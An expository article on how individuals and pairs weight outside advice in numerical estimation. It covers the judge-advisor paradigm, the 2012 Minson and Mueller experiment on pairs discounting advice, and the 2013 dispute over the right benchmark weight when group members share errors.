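# How groups and committees take advice, compared with individuals

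## How advice-taking is measured and what individuals do with advice

In the psychology of judgement, advice-taking is the use of someone else's opinion in forming one's own. Psychologists have measured it since the 1990s, mostly with numerical estimates such as dates, prices, distances and forecasts. For most of that time they studied one person consulting one adviser. Since 2012, a smaller number of experiments have studied pairs and groups taking advice, and some recent ones have used an AI system as the adviser. The group experiments use the procedure, measure and standard of good advice-taking developed for individuals.

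### The judge-advisor system

The standard experiment is called the judge-advisor system, which researchers usually trace to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). The adviser gives an opinion, but only the judge makes the decision. The judge first makes an estimate alone, then sees the adviser's estimate, then gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. The judge and adviser rarely meet. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 samples, 111 of which received their advice through a computer.

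The first experiment in Yaniv's (2004) *Receiving Other People's Advice* is typical. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their earlier answer beside the estimate of an adviser identified only by a letter, and gave a final answer. The computer drew the advisers' estimates at random from fifty answers that people had given in an earlier study. Each question had a different adviser and the students never saw the correct dates, so they could not learn how accurate the advisers were. They earned a small bonus for each final answer with a smaller than average error.

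The measure that comes out of this procedure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the initial estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

In Yaniv's sample question, the judge first answers 1905 and the adviser says 1830. Suppose the judge then changes the answer to 1885. The judge has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 75, or about 0.27. Staying at 1905 would give 0, switching to 1830 would give 1, and averaging the two would give 0.5.

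The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero. Researchers treat those trials as missing. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) lost between 0.7% and 4.6% of their observations this way. A judge can also move away from the advice, which gives a value below 0, or overshoot it, which gives a value above 1. Researchers usually replace such values with 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

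Truncation usually affects few trials, under 5% in both Yaniv's first experiment and those of Wang and Du. But *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports that 26% of values fell outside the range of 0 to 1 when people answered on a slider with a mouse, probably largely because their hands slipped. Truncating these data created peaks at 0 and 1 that were absent from the raw data. Bailey and colleagues point out that truncation also makes judges look slightly better than they are, because someone who moves away from the advice is counted as having ignored it.

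An average weight can also be misleading. A judge who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising between the two estimates. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) cites four earlier experiments in which judges picked one of the two estimates close to half the time and averaged them only about a fifth of the time.

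The measure also tracks only the judge's best guess. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, distinguish revising a best guess from revising the range of probabilities around it. A judge who keeps the same number but becomes much more confident in it still scores 0, despite having made some use of the advice.

### Why averaging works

Any estimate is the sum of the truth, a systematic error (a tendency to guess too high or too low) and a random error. Averaging two estimates helps to the extent that their errors point in opposite directions. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) illustrate this in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*. If the true value is 100 and two people guess 110 and 120, picking one guess at random gives an expected error of 15. The average, 115, is also off by 15, so averaging doesn't help. If the second person guesses 80 instead, a random pick still has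 an expected error of 15, but the average, 95, is off by only 5.

Averaging the two estimates therefore never does worse, in expectation, than picking one at random, and it does better whenever they fall on opposite sides of the truth. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this pattern bracketing. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so the sample answers of 1905 (36 years too late) and 1830 (39 years too early) bracket the truth. Their midpoint is off by less than two years, compared with 16 for the judge who stopped at 1885.

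In practice a judge's alternative to averaging is to stick with the first estimate, and here the conditions are a bit different. If both estimates lie on the same side of the truth, averaging helps only when the adviser is the more accurate of the two. If they lie on opposite sides, the adviser's error can be almost three times the judge's and the average will still win. (With a truth of 100, a judge at 110 and an adviser at 70, the average is 90 and the judge breaks even.)

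Averaging can improve accuracy even when estimates seldom bracket the truth. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date forty historical events. Two students' answers fell on opposite sides of the true date only 17.6% of the time, yet averaging a student's answer with another random student's improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

When people's estimates are wrong in the same direction, averaging them does not remove the error they share. For example, two people who learned the same wrong date from the same textbook cannot correct it by consulting each other.

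Larrick and Soll found, across several kinds of task, that many people believe the average of several judgements is no more accurate than the average judge. This belief weakened when the researchers made it easier to see that the judgements bracketed the truth, with some too high and others too low.

How much weight should the advice get, then? Bednarik and Schultze derive an answer for the simplest case, in which judge and adviser have no systematic error and their random errors are independent. Write V<sub>J</sub> for the variance of the judge's errors (their average squared size) and V<sub>A</sub> for the variance of the adviser's. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the error variance of the final estimate is

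(1 − w)² × V<sub>J</sub> + w² × V<sub>A</sub>

and this is smallest when

w = V<sub>J</sub> ÷ (V<sub>J</sub> + V<sub>A</sub>).

When judge and adviser are equally accurate, w is 0.5. When the judge's error variance is three times the adviser's, w is 0.75. Most of the literature measures advice-taking against the equal-accuracy weight of 0.5, which is also the sensible default when judge and adviser come from the same population and nobody knows which is better. Advice discounting means giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, so when the two are equally accurate, it means any weight below 0.5. Researchers disagree about whether the same benchmark suits a judge made up of two or more people.

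The formula also shows that a judge who moves only 30% of the way toward an equally accurate adviser's estimate still gets most of the benefit of the advice. A weight of 0.5 cuts the error variance to 50% of what the judge had alone, and a weight of 0.3 cuts it to 58%. Yaniv found a similarly small loss in his data. Raising every weight by 0.17, his estimate of the shortfall, would have reduced the students' errors by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant. The loss grows when the adviser is much better than the judge, because the best weight is then far above 0.5.

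### What individuals do

The students in Yaniv's first experiment gave advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. As a group, they had no good reason to favor their own estimates, since the advisers were slightly more accurate (a mean error of about 50 years, against 56 for the students). The advice still reduced the students' mean error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Their discounting also reflected how much they knew, as those who knew more history gave the advice a weight of 0.20 and those who knew less gave it 0.33.

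The broadest evidence comes from Bailey and colleagues, who pooled 346 effect sizes (here, average weights from separate experimental conditions) covering 17,296 people in 53 articles. The overall weight of advice was 0.39. The experimenters' description of the adviser mattered most. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, such as "another participant", and 48% when it suggested high quality. The judges' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference, although very few studies included children or people over 65.

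These figures are probably a little high. The pattern of results suggested that some studies finding low weights were never published, and a standard correction for this lowered the three estimates to 29%, 36% and 41%. When judges knew nothing particular about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on matters of opinion or forecasts.

The 50% benchmark applies to advisers who are as accurate as the person they advise, so the 48% weight given to good advisers is too low if they are more accurate. An experiment by Love and colleagues shows how large this gap can get. In it, 89 people judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display, with advice from a machine and feedback after every trial. In the first phase, the machine's average error was about a quarter of the participants' own. By the variance formula, its advice deserved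 a weight above 0.9, but participants gave it 0.57. They would have done better by copying it. Love and colleagues then made the machine much less accurate than the participants, and the weight fell to 0.32, which was if anything slightly too high. When they restored the machine's accuracy, the weight recovered only to 0.46. People adjust to the quality of advice in the right direction but by too little, and they underweight the best advisers most.

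### Why people discount advice

Yaniv's explanation is that judges discount advice because they know their own reasons but can only guess at the adviser's, so their own opinion seems better supported. This fits the finding that knowledgeable judges discount advice more, since they have more reasons to recall. An older explanation is that judges anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little. Wang and Du cite evidence from earlier studies against both explanations. People still discount advice in unfamiliar situations, where they have hardly any reasons of their own, and when they receive it before seeing the question, and so have no first estimate to anchor on.

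Wang and Du propose instead that people are too confident in their own estimates and trust the advice too little. They asked fifty students to estimate the number of coins in photographs of a glass, and found that the students gave advice a mean weight of 0.24. Ratings of confidence and trust together accounted for about half of the variation in weight between students. In a second study, they blurred the photographs for some participants, which lowered confidence. The weight on advice was 0.45 for blurred photographs, compared with 0.36 for clear ones. In a third study, advice from a trained "expert" received a weight of 0.51, and advice from a "novice" received 0.20.

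The evidence on confidence seems fairly convincing. The evidence on trust is weaker, partly because the expert's advice really was more accurate, as Wang and Du acknowledge. Their trust questionnaire also mostly measured whether people thought the advice was accurate, so the result explains little beyond the fact that people follow advice they believe to be accurate.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) found, in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, that judges discount advice even when they know how accurate the adviser is. Their 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots with the help of seven artificial advisers, which were on average as accurate as the participants. In one experiment, participants had to learn each adviser's accuracy from feedback. In the other, a screen also told them beforehand how accurate they and the adviser were. The mean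 weight on advice was 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, so the extra information made practically no difference. Participants discounted even advisers they knew to be much more accurate than themselves. The more overconfident participants discounted more.

People seem to use advice differently when they have an opinion of their own. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people tend to average the estimates of two others, but often ignore advice when one of the two estimates is theirs, even with identical feedback about past accuracy. Neither access to reasons nor a flattering view of oneself fully explained the difference. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked participants to estimate the calorie content of foods and prevented some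 from forming an estimate before they saw other people's. Those participants were less biased towards their own view and more accurate. No single explanation has been established, and several of these causes may well operate at once.

Nearly all of this research is about one person taking advice. Bailey and colleagues excluded group decisions from their analysis: 12 effects from groups and 11 from pairs, drawn from four papers, compared with 346 from individuals. Yet company boards, juries and cabinets take advice jointly, and their members start with separate opinions and have to settle on one answer. The first experiment to compare pairs with individuals found that pairs discounted advice even more.

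## The 2012 experiment: pairs gave advice less weight and felt surer

Before 2012, the best-known explanation for why groups ignore outsiders was groupthink, a theory that the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971. Janis studied White House decisions that ended badly, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He concluded that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining their plans critically.

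According to Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022), Janis thought that groupthink required cohesion, but that cohesion alone wasn't enough. In his theory, the risk rises when a group works in isolation, has a leader who favors one option, lacks methodical procedures, draws its members from similar backgrounds or is under severe stress. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on dissenters and shield the group from unwelcome information. They ignore new evidence about the risks of their chosen plan and make little attempt to use experts. Janis defined groupthink as a decline in thinking and moral judgement "as a result of group pressures" (quoted in Nautilus, *What Makes Group Decisions Go Wrong. And Right*).

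A case study of a group that ignored a warning can't show that the same people would have listened if each had decided alone, and Janis mostly picked cases that he already knew had gone wrong. Experiments have given Janis's theory little support. Aldag, who has criticized it since the 1990s, describes a role-playing experiment from 2000 that tested 23 of its predictions. Two held up, and seven of the other relationships were significant in the opposite direction. Another study found that members of cohesive groups censored themselves less and dissented more. These tests may be a little unfair to Janis, who meant the theory to apply only to very stressful decisions, but in that case it doesn't apply to an ordinary committee forecasting next year's sales.

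Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with Others Increases Decision Confidence*, studied the narrower question of how talking to other people affects a decision that each person then makes alone. Their participants predicted sports results or chose how much risk to take in hypothetical dilemmas. Talking made them more confident, but in the sports studies it didn't make their predictions more accurate or help them know which predictions to trust. Even when everyone else in the discussion opposed their choice, many participants neither changed it nor became less sure of it.

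Heath and Gonzalez's explanation, which they called "rationale construction", is that people who have to explain a choice to others build a case for it, which makes them surer. In a third study, participants built a case for their position without talking to anyone, and their confidence still rose. These studies are good evidence that talking can raise confidence without improving decisions. They don't show how that confidence affects advice-taking, because the participants never had to agree on a joint answer and had no outside adviser.

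The closest forerunner was Rantilla's (2000) University of Illinois dissertation, *The Role of Expert Advice Formation Individual and Group Decision Making*. Rantilla gave 767 people four scenarios containing advice from several experts and compared the decisions of individuals and groups. The advice ranged from ambiguous statements to numerical probabilities. Both individuals and groups came closer to the best decision when the advice was more precise, but felt most confident when it was in words. To Rantilla's surprise, groups were no more confident than individuals, and their decisions were not much better.

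This result counts against the idea that groups are always surer of themselves than individuals. But Rantilla's participants read the experts' advice before they decided anything, so they had no earlier answer to defend, and the study can't measure how far advice moves a group from an opinion it already holds.

### How the experiment worked

Minson and Mueller (2012), in *The Cost of Collaboration*, compared pairs with individuals in the role of judge. They called a pair a "dyad", as most later papers do. They recruited 252 people at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Working in pairs may not improve performance* (2012) reports that most were students at the university and the rest came from the local community. The published statistics imply that 92 worked alone and the other 160 formed 80 pairs.

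Everyone estimated nine percentages about the United States. *How Teams Reject Good Advice* (Roberto, 2012) gives one question as an example, which asked what share of the members of Congress were Catholic. Another asked what share of households owned pets. Percentages make errors easy to compare across questions, and they limit how wrong anyone can be, since no answer can be above 100.

Minson and Mueller varied whether the judge and the adviser were each an individual or a pair, which made four conditions. In a 2011 draft of their abstract, they had compared only pairs advised by pairs with individuals advised by individuals. That comparison alone could not show whether a difference came from who was taking the advice or from who was giving it.

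In the first round, the partners in each pair discussed the questions and agreed on one estimate for each. These were dependent pairs, because neither partner wrote down a private estimate before talking, as members of an independent pair do. Minson and Mueller (2013) later pointed out that people outside the laboratory often work together without first recording their own estimates. Without those private estimates, nobody knows what the two partners thought before they influenced each other.

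In the second round, the judges saw the estimates of another individual or pair and could revise their own. These estimates were real answers from other participants, given without reasons. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, participants could earn a $30 bonus in each round but lost $1 for every percentage point of error, so they had a financial reason to use good advice.

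### Pairs moved less

On average, pairs moved 19.5% of the way toward the advice and individuals moved 32.3%. The result for individuals is similar to that in other experiments, where judges who know nothing special about the adviser move a little over a third of the way. Pairs gave advice about three fifths as much weight as individuals did, which later papers round to two thirds.

| Judge | Weight on an individual's advice | Weight on a pair's advice |
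|---|---:|---:|
| Individual | 31.6% | 33.2% |
| Pair | 19.1% | 19.9% |

Suppose the judge's first answer is 30% and the adviser's is 50%. At these average weights, an individual judge would move to about 36.5% and a pair to about 34%. The difference on any one question is small, but it goes in the same direction whichever kind of adviser the judge has.

The weights also varied a lot within each condition. The standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) was between 26 and 32 percentage points, more than twice the gap between pairs and individuals. Weights with such low averages can vary this much only if many are at or near zero and a few are high. The pairs therefore probably left many of their answers unchanged, and Minson told The Daily Pennsylvanian that they were far less likely than individuals to adjust their responses.

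The table also shows that judges gave a pair's advice practically no more weight than an individual's. Individual judges gave it 1.6 points more and pairs gave it 0.8 points more, but neither difference was statistically reliable. This seems inconsistent of the pairs, who were surer of their own estimates because two people had made them. One possible reason is that each judge had only one kind of adviser, so those advised by a pair had no individual's estimates for comparison and may not have thought about how many people had made the estimates they saw. It's also unclear how much extra weight a pair's advice deserved in this experiment, since the pairs' first estimates were only slightly better than the individuals'.

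Minson and Mueller argued that deciding jointly is enough to make people take less advice. Earlier researchers had blamed particular features of a group, as Janis blamed cohesion. Two people answering factual questions in a laboratory have no appointed leader, no majority that can outvote a dissenter and no shared policy to protect, and the only stakes here were bonuses of up to $60. If the effect appears in this setting, an organization can't assume that choosing an impartial chair or encouraging dissent will prevent it.

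The experiment shows that the effect doesn't require the special circumstances that Janis described. Minson and Mueller said only that joint judgement "also contributes" to the neglect of outside views, so cohesion or a domineering leader could still increase that neglect. The experiment doesn't completely exclude social pressure, because one member of a pair can dominate the other or go along with an answer to be polite.

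### Confidence as the explanation

Minson and Mueller proposed that pairs take less advice because working together makes people more confident. They asked participants how confident they were in their estimates. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019), who copied the procedure closely in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, describe a similar measure in which participants rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that each estimate was within ten percentage points of the truth. In both studies, the members of a pair gave separate ratings, which the researchers averaged. The pairs' higher confidence therefore reflects how sure each member felt, rather than a show of confidence the two put on together.

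The pairs were more confident than the individuals, and a mediation analysis linked this to their lower use of advice. This kind of analysis measures how much of the difference between pairs and individuals remains after accounting for confidence. If pairs discount advice only because they are more confident, a pair and an individual who are equally confident should move equally far toward the advice. According to the 2011 draft, confidence "fully mediated" the effect, meaning that it accounted for the whole difference, but the published abstract omits the word "fully".

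Mediation analysis is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes confidence directly. Minson and Mueller did not randomly vary people's confidence independently of whether they worked in a pair, so something else about working in a pair could have raised confidence and, separately, reduced the use of advice.

For instance, a pair has to reach a new agreement before it can change an answer. Suppose each member alone would revise half of the answers, and the pair revises an answer only when both want to. If their wishes are independent, the pair will revise a quarter of its answers, even if neither member is surer than before. Reopening a settled question also takes effort and can be awkward, especially if one partner has already given way.

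Still, other studies support the confidence explanation. Heath and Gonzalez had shown that talking raises confidence. Wang and Du later blurred the photographs that individuals were judging, which lowered their confidence and so made them take more advice. These findings cover both steps of the explanation, but they come from different tasks, and only the second concerns advice.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested a different starting point when he commented on Minson and Mueller's draft in May 2011. He built on Yaniv's idea that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Mercier argued that while two partners disagree, each can test the other's reasons, which improves their answer. Once they agree, both have reasons for the same view and neither has reasons for the adviser's. The pair is then like an individual who receives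 contrary advice, except that two people are better than one at finding reasons to reject it.

Mercier compared this to group polarization, in which people who lean the same way become more extreme after talking. On his account, the timing of the advice should also matter. If partners see the advice before discussing the question, it may be closer to one partner's opinion than to the other's, and that partner can then argue for it. Even partners who agree might move further toward the advice if they see it before learning that they agree.

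Minson replied that the results were compatible with Yaniv's idea but could be explained without it. Pairs can improve on individuals without exchanging reasons, for example by trading numbers until they reach one they both accept, as in Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011). Minson also doubted that access to reasons explained discounting even in individuals. Soll and Mannes had tested that explanation and found little support for it. In a further study, then unpublished, Minson had asked people to consider a partner's reasons explicitly. They discounted the partner's estimate even more, because they thought the partner's reasons were worse than their own.

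These replies weaken Mercier's explanation but don't rule it out. Trading numbers shows that a pair can become more accurate without giving reasons, but not that it can become more resistant to advice without them. The two explanations may also describe the same process at different stages, since finding more reasons for an answer is one way to become more confident in it. To separate them, an experiment would have to compare how pairs who exchange reasons and pairs who exchange only numbers respond to the same advice. Minson did agree that advice would work differently if it came before the joint estimate, but expected this because the advice would act as an anchor.

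### What the pairs lost

The pairs' first estimates were only marginally more accurate than the individuals'. This result surprised Minson most, since she and Mueller had expected pairs to be much more accurate. After the second round, even that small difference was gone, because the individuals had made more use of the advice.

Estimates from the two rounds can also be compared by how many people contributed to them. An individual advised by an individual draws on two people, and a pair advised by a pair draws on four. If people's errors are independent and the final answer gives each person equal weight, an answer from four people should have half the error variance of an answer from two. But the estimates that drew on four people were no better than those that drew on two or three. One possible reason is that the pairs gave advice too little weight. Another is that partners who talk before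 writing anything down may no longer contribute two separate opinions.

Minson and Mueller found that pairs gave advice less weight than individuals did, but were no better at judging whether their own estimate or the adviser's was more accurate. This matters because a pair that ignored poor estimates and adopted excellent ones could give advice little weight on average and still do very well.

Minson and Mueller then calculated what the pairs' answers would have been if they had given advice as much weight as individuals did. This in effect raised the pairs' average weight of advice from 0.195 to about 0.32, while keeping their initial estimates and the advice the same. The resulting answers were significantly more accurate than the pairs' actual answers.

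"Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the loss, which could still be small. The variance formula for combining two estimates gives a rough idea of its size. If the judge and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving the advice a weight of 0.195 leaves 69% of the judge's original error variance, while a weight of 0.323 leaves 56%. The typical error, measured as the square root of the variance, is about 9% smaller at the higher weight. The improvement would be smaller if the judge and adviser tended to err in the same direction, as people often do on factual questions.

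The calculation also uses individuals as the benchmark for the pairs, although individuals usually take too little advice themselves. It shows that these pairs would have gained by moving further toward the advice, but not how far they should have gone.

Minson told the Association for Psychological Science that "the collaborative process itself is the problem", but didn't recommend giving up on teamwork. She advised managers to use it sparingly, because the second person adds the most and each further person adds less, and to warn teams that working together will make them overconfident. This advice depends on the view that pairs were wrong to give an adviser less weight than individuals did. Within months, other psychologists disputed that view, arguing that a pair's estimate already combines two people's opinions.

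## The 2013 dispute: how much weight should a pair give an adviser?

Suppose three people who know equally little about pets estimate the share of American households that own one at 30%, 40% and 50%. Nobody knows whose estimate is best, so it is sensible to take the plain average, 40%. If the first two had already agreed on 35% before hearing the third person's 50%, they would reach the same answer by moving 5 points, a third of the way to 50%. An individual who hears one other person's estimate should move halfway.

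Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, psychologists at the universities of Göttingen and Hildesheim, made this objection in a letter to *Psychological Science*, which had published Minson and Mueller's experiment. They sent the letter in May 2012, and the journal printed it in 2013 with a reply from Minson and Mueller.

### The case for one third

In their letter, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt objected to comparing the raw weight that pairs and individuals gave to advice. That comparison treats the judges' first estimates as equally good, although a pair's estimate comes from two people. Schultze and colleagues proposed comparing how far each kind of judge fell short of the weight it should have given. If nobody knows who is more accurate, they reasoned, every person involved deserves an equal share, so advice from a pair deserves two thirds of the weight when the judge is an individual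 and half when the judge is another pair.

| Judge | Adviser | Weight deserved | Weight given | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pair | Pair | 50.0% | 19.9% | 30.1 |
| Pair | Individual | 33.3% | 19.1% | 14.2 |
| Individual | Pair | 66.7% | 33.2% | 33.5 |
| Individual | Individual | 50.0% | 31.6% | 18.4 |

All four shortfalls were statistically significant, so both pairs and individuals took too little advice on average. But pairs were no worse than individuals. Their shortfall averaged about 22 points, compared with 26 for individuals, a difference that could easily be due to chance (F = 0.70, p = .40). On this reading, pairs gave advice less weight because it was worth less to them.

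Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt could do this using only the published averages, standard deviations and sample sizes, because subtracting a fixed number from every weight in a condition changes the average but not the spread. Their whole disagreement with Minson and Mueller is therefore about the numbers in the "deserved" column.

However, this result does not show that pairs and individuals discount advice equally. Weights varied so much between judges that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from pairs doing about 5 points worse to pairs doing about 13 points better. The result also depends on the letter's use of subtraction to compare the weight given with the weight deserved. If we divide instead, pairs do slightly worse than individuals, even with the benchmark most favorable to pairs. Pairs gave an individual's advice 57% of the weight it deserved, while individuals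 gave it 63%. For a pair's advice, the figures are 40% and 50%.

The letter did find a difference between the two kinds of adviser. Judges fell about 32 points short of the benchmark when a pair advised them and 16 points short when an individual did (F = 11.76, p < .001). Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt called this an "overlooked gem" in the data. People seemed to recognize the advantage of pairs over individuals when they were in a pair themselves, but not when a pair was advising them. This finding depends on the benchmark even more than the first. Judges gave both kinds of advice nearly the same weight, so almost the whole gap comes from the assumption that a pair's advice deserved 16.7 points more.

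On whether a pair's estimate was worth two people's, Schultze and colleagues later explained that they had relied on earlier research in which groups did at least as well as the average of their members' separate estimates. Unlike Minson and Mueller's pairs, the group members in most of those experiments had to write down their own estimates before they talked.

### The reply: two people, but not two opinions

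Minson and Mueller replied that two people who start discussing a question immediately don't contribute two independent opinions, because each partner's view shapes the other's before either has settled on a number. Minson and Mueller offered two calculations from their data.

For the first, they took individuals who had received advice from another individual and averaged each judge's first estimate with the adviser's, to show what two people produce without talking. The averages were off by a mean of 34.4 percentage points and the pairs' joint estimates by 40.4, a significant difference (p < .03). By this measure, talking made two people less accurate than averaging their separate estimates would have.

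The direction of this result is believable, but the numbers are odd. Schultze and colleagues describe the 2012 measure of accuracy as the average distance from the truth across the nine percentages. When they asked German students the same nine questions, individuals and pairs were both off by about 16 points. An average miss of 40 points would be very large. Someone who answered 50% to every question would do better unless most of the true values were below 10% or above 90%. Neither the Catholic share of Congress nor the share of households with pets is close to either range.

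The letter doesn't explain how Minson and Mueller computed the two figures, so they may be on a different scale from the one printed. They could be errors relative to the true value, in which case missing a true value of 30% by 12 points would count as a 40% error. Or they could be square roots of the errors, which researchers sometimes use to reduce the influence of large errors. The square root of 0.163 is 0.404, so an error of 40.4 on that scale would correspond to about 16 points, close to the later results. Both explanations are guesses, and it would be unwise to quote the six-point loss as a difference in percentage points.

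The second calculation measured how far each judge would have had to move, on each question, to reach the correct answer. If a pair says 30%, the adviser says 50% and the truth is 40%, the right weight was 50%. The right weight averaged 52.9% when individuals advised pairs and 47.1% when pairs advised individuals. Neither differed significantly from 50%, and both were far from the equal-weights benchmarks of 33.3% and 66.7%, respectively.

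With these figures in the "deserved" column, the results again support Minson and Mueller's original conclusion. The pairs' average shortfall rises to about 32 points and the individuals' falls to 16. A pair's advice also no longer deserves extra weight, so there is no extra value for people to overlook.

I would put less trust in the 52.9% than this suggests.

When both estimates fall on the same side of the truth, no weighted average of them can equal it. If the pair says 30%, the adviser says 50% and the truth is 60%, the pair would have to give the adviser a weight of 150% to be right. Researchers usually cut such weights back to 0% or 100%, and if Minson and Mueller did so, their average mostly reflects how often the adviser was closer than the judge. Schultze and colleagues found that on these nine questions, two German students' answers fell on opposite sides of the truth only 9% of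 the time, though Americans may have done better on questions about their own country. When nearly everyone errs in the same direction, one person will be closer than the average of two others about half of the time, even if all three answered separately. We would therefore expect a figure near 50% whether or not the pairs had lost their independence by talking.

The first calculation doesn't have this problem, and later work supports it. In *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (2018), Minson and Mueller, with Larrick, compared discussion with averaging. Pairs who talked without first making their own estimates were much less accurate, because they considered a narrower range of answers. When partners made their own estimates first, discussion worked about as well as averaging on questions whose answers have a naturally limited range, such as percentages.

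The two letters also differ in the standard used to judge the pairs. People can follow a rule of equal weighting before they know anything about accuracy. Minson and Mueller calculated their weights afterwards from the correct answers, which no pair had seen. A pair could therefore have been sensible to weight equally and still have done badly by Minson and Mueller's standard.

### The best weight when members share errors

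Both positions are special cases of one formula. Suppose a group has N members, each with an error variance of 1, and any two members' errors have a correlation of r. If r is 0, knowing one member's error doesn't help you predict another's, and if r is 1, all members make the same error.

If the group's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, its error is the sum of their errors divided by N. The variance of that sum has N terms of 1, one for each member, and N(N − 1) terms of r, one for each member paired with each other member. Dividing by N² gives the group's error variance:

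V = (1 + (N − 1)r) ÷ N

Now add an adviser with no systematic error, whose random errors have variance T and are unrelated to the group's. The best weight follows from Bednarik and Schultze's rule for an individual, with the group's error variance in place of the judge's:

w = V ÷ (V + T).

For a pair, V is (1 + r) ÷ 2, which gives these weights:

| Correlation between the partners' errors | Pair's error variance | Best weight, adviser as accurate as one member (T = 1) | Best weight, much better adviser (T = 0.25) |
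|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 43% | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 80% |

The top row is the equal-weights benchmark, and the bottom row is close to Minson and Mueller's position. In the middle row, the pair is worth 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3 independent people. Clemen and Winkler (1985) made the general point, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Adding members doesn't remove this limit, because V falls toward r rather than zero as N grows. With a correlation of 0.5, even a huge group is worth no more than two independent people.

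When the adviser was an individual, Minson and Mueller's pairs gave the advice a weight of 19.1%, while individual judges gave it 18.4 points less than it deserved. Pairs therefore underweighted the advice more than individuals did, as Minson and Mueller claimed, if it deserved more than 37.5% from a pair. It does once the correlation between the two members' errors (r) is above 0.2, a fairly low threshold for two people who have just discussed the question.

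Comparing 40.4 with 34.4 gives a rough estimate, but it depends on the scale of the printed figures, which is in doubt. Suppose two people who don't talk have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, so that their average has a variance of 0.5. If the printed figures are proportional to the size of the errors, the pairs' variance was about 0.69 and an individual's advice deserved a weight of 41%. If they are proportional to the square root of that size, the pairs' variance was about 0.95 and the advice deserved 49%. Either weight favors Minson and Mueller, but 41% is about midway between the two letters' positions.

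The choice of benchmark affects accuracy much less than the pairs' underweighting of advice did. For a pair whose members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, with an adviser as accurate as each member, the best weight on the advice is 43%. Using 33% raises the error variance by only 4%, and using 50% raises it by 2%. Using 19%, as the real pairs did, raises it by 23%.

The last column of the table matters more in practice. An adviser with an error variance of 0.25 makes errors half as large as a typical member's, and should get at least two thirds of the weight even from a pair whose members are completely independent. If that pair gave the advice only 20%, its error variance would be twice as large as with the best weighting. A pair has reason to give an equal's advice less weight than an individual would, because it already has two opinions, but it should still give most of the weight to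 an adviser who is much better informed.

*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies the same rule to the reverse case, an expert listening to a group. It finds that even an expert who is more accurate than the group as a whole should give the group's opinion some weight.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the group's estimate as a plain average of its members' estimates, but real groups can do better or worse than that. If one partner supplies 80% of the joint answer, the pair's error variance is 0.68 of one person's, even if their errors are independent, and an adviser as accurate as either partner deserves 40% of the weight. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* found that on questions with a very wide range of possible answers, discussion helped people catch enormous mistakes, which could make a group more accurate than the average of its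 members' estimates.

It also assumes the adviser has no systematic error. If the adviser tends to guess too high and the group doesn't, the square of that bias belongs in T, and the advice deserves less weight. And it minimizes squared error, which counts a miss of 20 points as four times as bad as a miss of 10. Participants in the 2012 experiment lost $1 per percentage point, so for them the larger miss was only twice as bad. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014), which models crowds with biased and correlated members, warns that switching to absolute error can change the conclusions.

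Another problem is that neither the pair nor the adviser knows V, T or r. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues examine why economists who estimate the best weights for combining forecasts often do worse than those who take a simple average. Estimated weights contain errors, which can reduce accuracy by more than the better weighting improves it. This is a decent argument for equal weights as a working rule when people have no track record to go on, but a weaker one when the pair has good evidence that the adviser is better.

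The assumption that matters most for the dispute is that the adviser's errors are unrelated to the group's. If they have a covariance of C (a measure of how far they move together), the error variance of the final estimate gains a term, 2w(1 − w)C, and the best weight becomes

w = (V − C) ÷ (V + T − 2C).

Suppose the adviser comes from the same population as the partners, is as accurate as each of them, and has errors that correlate with each partner's as strongly as the partners' errors correlate with each other. Then T is 1 and C equals r. For a pair, the top of the fraction is (1 − r) ÷ 2 and the bottom is three times that, so the best weight for the advice is one third for any correlation below 1. Shared errors make the advice less useful, because no weighting can remove them, but weighting all three people equally is still best.

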